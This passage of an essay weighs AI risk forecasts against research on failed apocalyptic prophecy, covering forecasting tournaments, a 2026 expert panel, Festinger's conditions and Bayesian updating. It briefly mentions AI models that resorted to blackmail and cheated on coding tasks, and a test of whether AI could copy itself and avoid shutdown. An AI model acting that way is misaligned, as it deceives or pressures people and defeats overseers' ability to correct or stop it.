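| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. But where progress was slow, the experts overestimated it by more than the superforecasters did. The experts' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts' forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect fast change in general.

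The two groups were about equally accurate across all the answered questions. The typical member of either group did worse than a formula that extended the current trend, much like the experts in Tetlock's earlier study. Accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with how much danger a person saw by 2100. The superforecasters' errors on AI are a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress, but the tournament does not support trusting whoever is most worried.

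### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, including Tetlock, had 11 people who were concerned about AI argue with 11 skeptics for eight weeks. The concerned participants were experts on the subject, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

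The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group's median probability of one caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, and the concerned group's went from 250 times the skeptics' to about 170 times.

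Even this small change does not seem to have come entirely from argument. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 was released.

The skeptics gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 88 percent. They disagreed more about what would follow and how fast. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance.

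The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would show that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points, from 22.7. Most of the questions will be settled in 2030, and nobody can yet say which group's view of the near future was better.

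### The panel of 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AGI. The institute's definition required AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of it happening before 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

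Those dates leave out the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the chance conditional on its happening this century reaches 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put that conditional chance at 50 percent before 2050 and 75 percent before 2065, so the year with an even chance overall is around 2057. The AI Futures Project's authors gave at least a 35 percent chance of a more demanding kind of AI before 2028. The panel answered half a year before METR's report, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of decades.

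Nine months earlier, the panel had also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters started lower than the experts and moved about twice as far. All three groups expected models to complete coding tasks of 3 to 3.5 hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. METR measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

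### Forecasts of what AI could not do

In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had predicted something of the kind in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

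The statistician Nate Silver predicted in 2025 that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026 AI forecasters equaled or beat top humans on the usual kinds of question, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on less usual kinds, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election.

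Some people who had expected slower progress changed their forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AGI was not around the corner, but Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, but his forecasts of AI progress were still too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He had also given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027.

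Todd named two mistakes that had led him to underestimate progress. He had assumed that the faster progress since 2024 would partly fade, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10 to 20. He reports that his forecasts improved after he corrected both. By contrast, he later thought that his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' annual revenue by the end of 2026 might prove too high.

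Todd's verdict that almost everyone underestimated AI depends partly on the measures he chose. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, discusses cases where forecasters overshot. It also points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, if one of them thinks the tests measure little that matters. Todd himself notes that heads of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

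## Whether findings on failed prophecy apply to AI risk researchers

The comparison between AI and religious apocalypse was first applied to people who were hopeful about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books about robots.

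Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, drew mainly on the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both wrote that the body limits what people can learn and then dies. They predicted that machines would soon outthink humans, and that people would then copy their minds into machines, live forever in cyberspace and bring back the dead as simulations.

This parallel is close, but Moravec and Kurzweil promised salvation. Moravec thought antisocial software would sell poorly and companies would soon stop making it. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone agrees with him about how powerful AI will become, but about little else. Geraci's evidence therefore applies better to AI enthusiasts than to researchers who warn about AI, although he has since written a book on existential risk, according to the podcast Hunger for Wholeness.

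The investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to people who warn about AI. In a June 2023 essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, he wrote that "AI risk" had become a cult. He quoted Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, adding references to AI in brackets. The definition ends with a purified world in which believers are rewarded, and the only equivalents Andreessen gave were a ban on AI and the satisfaction of having been right.

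People who expect superintelligence within a few years fit the loose definition of a millenarian group, since they expect an imminent and total transformation of the world. Those who also expect extinction fit Norman Cohn's stricter definition badly, because Cohn's believers look forward to being saved together, and extinction would kill everyone, including the people who predicted it.

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put AI enthusiasts and people worried about AI in one category. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs and communities, including transhumanism, effective altruism and the rationalist community that Yudkowsky founded. They trace much of the drive to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics in the paper that DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* quotes Torres calling the bundle "a new, secular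 religion" whose followers intend to build heaven themselves.

Brennan agrees that the label helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. But Torres and Gebru apply it to both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone, and Andreessen, who thinks delaying it will cause deaths. If both belong to one religion, belonging to it tells us little about what a person expects from AI. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they believe AI might cause extinction within 30 years. According to Brennan, Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research.

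### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Geraci wrote that the promises in these books matter to public debate "whether or not they are plausible". He explained where the ideas came from and why they spread, and left others to judge whether they were accurate.

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a six-step script common to millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. He finds each step in talk about AI and concludes that the resemblance makes its warnings less of a concern for policy.

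That conclusion doesn't follow, because a surgeon's advice fits the script too. The patient's body is failing, the surgeon warns of a burst appendix, the pain gets worse, the patient may die, the surgeon operates and the patient recovers. Thelot also combines the enthusiasts' prophecy of freedom from mortal bodies with the threat to survival that the worriers describe, so the full script fits the debate between them better than it fits either group.

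Why people hold a belief can still matter. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a community would warn of an AI catastrophe, whether or not the danger was real. Its warning would then not be evidence for or against the danger, because it would be equally likely in both cases. A listener would still have to look at the arguments.

The same goes for motives. Andreessen suggests that some people who warn about AI want credit for the importance of their work and that others are paid to be afraid. By contrast, in a passage from *The AI Con* quoted by Religion News Service, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna point out that many "AI Doomers" have built careers on developing AI, and suspect some of using talk of extinction to promote it. Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives is not enough. His own firm invests in AI, so a rule that discounted anyone with money at stake would also discount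 him.

### The five conditions

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter expected new fervor only where five conditions hold, so the next step is to check them for AI risk researchers.

The researchers differ widely in conviction. Yudkowsky is almost certain that AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, but the median concerned participant in the 2023 debate put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. Someone who gives that estimate thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen but is convinced that the risk is serious, and reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would not refute that belief. She may still organize her life around it, and many of these people chose their jobs because of it.

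Some AI risk researchers have probably made sacrifices that are hard to undo. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), by Ben Landau-Taylor, mentions people who respond to predictions of doom by forgoing children or no longer saving for retirement. He gives no numbers, and nobody seems to have counted such people among AI researchers. A career in AI safety is a weaker commitment than it looks, because a machine-learning researcher who decides that the danger is small can use her skills elsewhere, as chemists who worked on cold fusion in 1989 did when they left the field. Someone whose only job is to warn the public has more to lose by changing their mind.

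The belief must also be specific enough for events to refute it, and here the comparison with AI risk researchers begins to weaken. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title firmly predicts what will happen if superhuman AI is built but gives no date for when it will be built. Yudkowsky's early dates for nanotechnology and AGI did turn out wrong, but according to Landau-Taylor he now deliberately gives none. Landau-Taylor also observes that the most careful writers present their fears only as possible scenarios, so nobody can publicly prove them wrong.

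In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat this as the book's main fault. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about how developers train AI should make predictions about today's systems as well as future ones, and they call the book's method "more theology than science".

Yudkowsky and Soares cite current systems as showing signs of alien drives, including a model that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. Both theories predict this behavior, so it can't show which is right. A better test would be whether models behave in ways that no human motive explains.

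Barnett and colleagues have a stronger point about friendly behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it proves little, because developers trained the models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison is not quite fair, because the coworker was not trained to seem generous. But if friendly behavior is only weak evidence against the theory, hostile behavior should not be strong evidence for it unless hostility is much harder to explain in other ways.

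One reader replied that some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than today's. That may well be true, but it would be more persuasive if the people who believe it said in advance how capable a system must be before its good behavior would change their minds. Andreessen similarly asked in 2023 what would falsify the hypothesis and how anyone would recognize the danger zone.

Critics also cannot consistently call the same claim both untestable and failed. If nobody can test the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, then it has not failed, and research on failed prophecy does not apply to it. It would be better to ask, as Lakatos did, whether a research program's revisions lead to successful new predictions.

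Festinger and his coauthors also required undeniable evidence that the prophecy had failed, and that is mostly absent here too. The dates for some forecasts of what AI can do have passed, but a missed date for automated coding does not refute a belief about extinction. The clearest refutation would be a long period in which superintelligence existed and did no harm, but people could still disagree about how long is enough, because a system might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop.

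People who worry about AI have social support, including their own forums, employers and conferences. But they also argue a good deal among themselves. For example, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues there and offered in the comments to bet up to $10,000 against people who expect AGI soon. Dorothy Martin's followers had no comparable debate in the house in Oak Park.

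Two of the five conditions are mostly unmet, so Festinger's theory does not predict how these researchers will behave. The theory can also be wrong when all five are met, as it was for the Montana sect, which stopped recruiting. Anyone who claims that AI risk researchers will become more committed if the catastrophe doesn't happen therefore needs evidence about those researchers in particular.

### What an uneventful decade shows

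Whatever the researchers do, other people have to decide how much to trust them if nothing terrible happens. Suppose a listener is evenly divided between two views. One gives a 50 percent chance of catastrophe in the coming decade and the other gives 2 percent. The decade passes quietly. Her credence in the worried view should fall to

(0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 34 percent

If the worried view had given only a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, her credence in it would fall to about 48 percent. The table also includes a view that was nearly certain of catastrophe. Its last two columns combine both views into her overall estimate, assuming each view gives the same chance of catastrophe in the next decade as in the last.

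| Chance of catastrophe on the worried view | Credence in that view after a quiet decade | Her overall estimate before | Her overall estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 50.5% | 3% |
| 50% | 34% | 26% | 18% |
| 10% | 48% | 6% | 5.8% |

A decade without a catastrophe nearly refutes a confident prophecy but is only weak evidence against a cautious one. About eight such decades would count against the 10 percent view as much as one counts against the 50 percent view. A forecaster who gives low probabilities is hard to refute, but she is also asking people to believe a weaker claim.

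Scott Alexander makes the same point in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that nobody knows if 100 milligrams of an experimental drug is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander thinks people make the patient's mistake when they mock those who worried about earlier and smaller AI models.

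Alexander acknowledges that his argument works only where the danger keeps growing, as it does with the dose of a drug. It does not defend someone who warns before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, because that outcome does not grow more likely with each election. He compares AI to the drug because he thinks it must become powerful eventually. Andreessen would reject the comparison, since he thinks software will no more develop a will to kill than a toaster will. The doctor's story therefore shows that repeated warnings can be reasonable, but not that AI will become deadly once it is powerful enough.

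The calculation also treats every year as a test, but Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about what happens once somebody builds superintelligence. Suppose two forecasters expect superintelligence at the same time, but one thinks it would kill everyone with 95 percent probability and the other thinks 1 percent. Ten years without superintelligence give a listener no reason to favor either forecaster, because both predicted survival until then. If somebody builds it and everyone survives, a listener who had considered the two views equally likely should lower their credence in the first from 50 percent to about 5 percent.

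This affects how to judge people who slowly become less worried. The philosopher Carlsmith points out that a consistent person should never think her credence in something will more likely than not double later. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 percent should see at most a 50 percent chance that she will ever put it at 2 percent. If she thinks there is a good chance that the next model will alarm her, she should already be more worried than she is.

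When the prediction is extinction, the rule implies that everyone who lives to answer a second survey should be a little less worried, other things being equal. In the first example, the listener's credence in the worried view falls to 34 percent if she survives the decade. It would rise to 96 percent if the catastrophe came, but she would be dead. The chances of these two outcomes are 74 and 26 percent, so the weighted average is the 50 percent she started with. Good reasoning therefore produces some decline in worry over quiet years, and a critic should not read that decline as a loss of faith.

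### The argument from past failures

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for an apocalypse. A broader version of the argument includes earlier fears of new technology. As algon33 summarizes it in *The doomers were right*, people have warned that television would end reading and that machines would put textile workers out of work, yet the world has thrived. Some of these warnings were correct, since machines did put many hand weavers out of work.

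The list of dates makes a better argument, so it is worth taking at face value first. If each prediction had a 1.5 percent chance of coming true, the chance that 200 of them would all fail is

0.985^200 ≈ 5 percent

A record of 200 failures is therefore strong evidence that such predictions come true less than about 1.5 percent of the time. But 1.5 percent is a high probability for human extinction, more than ten times the median estimate of the skeptics in the 2023 debate.

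The record is also subject to an extreme form of survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to report a prophecy of extinction that came true. If 1,000 planets each had one such prophecy and it came true on 300 of them, historians on the other 700 would all write that prophecies of extinction had always failed. They would write the same thing if the prophecy had failed on all 1,000.

Anyone who accepts the calculation about the quiet decade, which used survival as evidence, cannot consistently dismiss the longer record of survival as uninformative, as some people do. Philosophers disagree about whether our own survival can count as evidence. In one familiar example, a dozen marksmen fire at a prisoner and he finds himself unharmed. He could never have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. If he may reason from his survival, so may we, and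 a long history without extinction does count against high estimates of the risk. Someone who rejects that reasoning should also reject the calculation about the quiet decade and leave the listener at 50 percent.

Predictions of disasters that would leave survivors avoid the problem. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly from the air. Landau-Taylor says people who made such predictions foresaw the bombing of cities but greatly overestimated its effects. The Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, and civilization survived. He also discusses predictions of famines in the 1970s, worldwide radioactive fallout and the exhaustion of minerals. A global collapse would have left plenty of witnesses, and none of those predicted has occurred, so this part of the record does favor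 the skeptics.

However, not all of these warnings were simply mistaken, because people acted on some of them. In the 1970s most wealthy countries forced industry to clean up its pollution, and manufacturers later replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm afterward. To score it, someone has to judge what would have happened if people had ignored it, and scorers will disagree about that.

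Most of the dates on Thelot's list come from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. When a date calculated from the Book of Daniel passes, that counts against the method of calculation but hardly bears on an argument about machine learning. The list does show that people often announce the end of the world without good grounds, so another announcement is, by itself, weak evidence that the world will end. Landau-Taylor thinks the case for AI doom has large gaps, but still wants people to judge each prediction on its technical merits.

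### Yudkowsky on departures

Yudkowsky himself used the research on failed prophecy in a December 2007 essay, *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. He began from the claim that cults often come back stronger after a shock, citing the Jehovah's Witnesses in 1975. He mentioned the usual explanation, cognitive dissonance, and then proposed another.

Yudkowsky suggested that a failed prophecy drives out a group's most skeptical members, leaving the group more fanatical on average. He compared this to cooling a cloud of atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, which lowers the average energy of those that remain. He took his example from *When Prophecy Fails*, in which one member walks out as soon as the saucer fails to land.

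Yudkowsky added to this composition effect that the people who remain hear only each other, so they may individually become more extreme as well. He advised groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified. So one of the most prominent people whom critics compare to a cult leader had used this literature to warn his readers about their own communities. In December 2022, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that effective altruism was probably going through this process.

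In November 2025, a LessWrong user noted that Kelly's paper should have consequences for Yudkowsky's essay. It does, mainly for the essay's starting point, that a group comes back stronger after its prophecy fails. Martin's group did not, and neither did the Witnesses, who baptized far fewer people and preached less after 1975. The essay's argument that a group becomes more extreme when its moderates leave doesn't depend on what happened in 1954. But it does depend on who leaves, and in Missoula three of the four early defectors had been central to the sect.

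In a December 2011 post, *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*, another LessWrong user had already discussed a case that the arithmetic cannot explain. Warren Jeffs, the leader of a polygamist Mormon sect, was in prison for life, and relatives of members reported that sex was now forbidden until the prison walls crumbled. Only 1 percent of the sect had left. If 100 members have an average conviction of 70 out of 100 and one with no conviction leaves, the average rises only to 70.7, so something else must have made the sect stricter. It may have been Jeffs alone, because a leader's order does not show that his followers believe more strongly than before.

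### Findings that might transfer

Several findings from the religious cases do not depend on dissonance or on a failed date, so they are more likely to apply to AI risk researchers.

Leaders' confidence is a poor guide to how confident their followers are. Leland Jensen and Neal Chase sounded far surer than the believers in Missoula. Similarly, anyone who judged the whole field of AI risk by Yudkowsky and Soares's book would expect near certainty, but the median concerned participant in 2023 gave 20 percent. The resemblance is limited, though, because the *AI 2027* forecasters published later dates when progress seemed slow and earlier ones when it sped up, whereas Chase claimed a perfect record.

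People may also take a long time to leave, and the reasons they give may hide the real one. Some exits are easy to see, such as that of a blogger who announced that they were no longer an "AI doomer", received hundreds of responses, and replied in *highlights from the comments on AI doom*. The blogger changed their mind about one part of the argument and defended another more strongly. They were debating how AI works, not reacting to a missed date. Exits are harder to see when people quietly take a job in another field and don't write about it.

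Public attention can't be used to count these people. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) notes that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and that the public then moved on while Soares did not. Soares's persistence is not evidence about the other signatories, but their names are the closest thing to a membership list that a researcher could hope for, and researchers studying QAnon had no such list.

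Departures could distort the average level of concern on both sides. If the most worried employees leave an AI company, its staff will seem more relaxed about the risks, and if the least worried leave a safety organization, its staff will seem more alarmed.

The AI Futures Project's November 2026 update offers a good opportunity for such a study, because it predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Researchers could ask the project's forecasters and a sample of their readers now, in confidence, how sure they are of that forecast, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much time they spend persuading others. They could ask the same people again early in 2028 and a year later, along with AI researchers who never accepted the forecast.

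They could also measure conviction with money, as Augenblick and his colleagues did with Harold Camping's followers. Suppose a forecaster receives $100 today and has to repay it in ten years only if there has been no catastrophe. Leaving out ordinary interest, the repayment at which she breaks even is

100 ÷ (1 − p)

where p is her probability of a catastrophe. That comes to $200 if she thinks the chance is 50 percent, $111 at 10 percent and $102 at 2 percent. An answer in dollars is harder to exaggerate for the sake of loyalty, though she might still accept a bad deal to make a point.

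If the forecast fails, moving it to 2029 or becoming less sure of the method would be an ordinary correction. Belief would have intensified only if the same individuals put the chance of catastrophe higher than before, with no new evidence from AI systems to justify it. The comparison group would help to show whether there was such evidence, because strong evidence should raise that group's estimates too.
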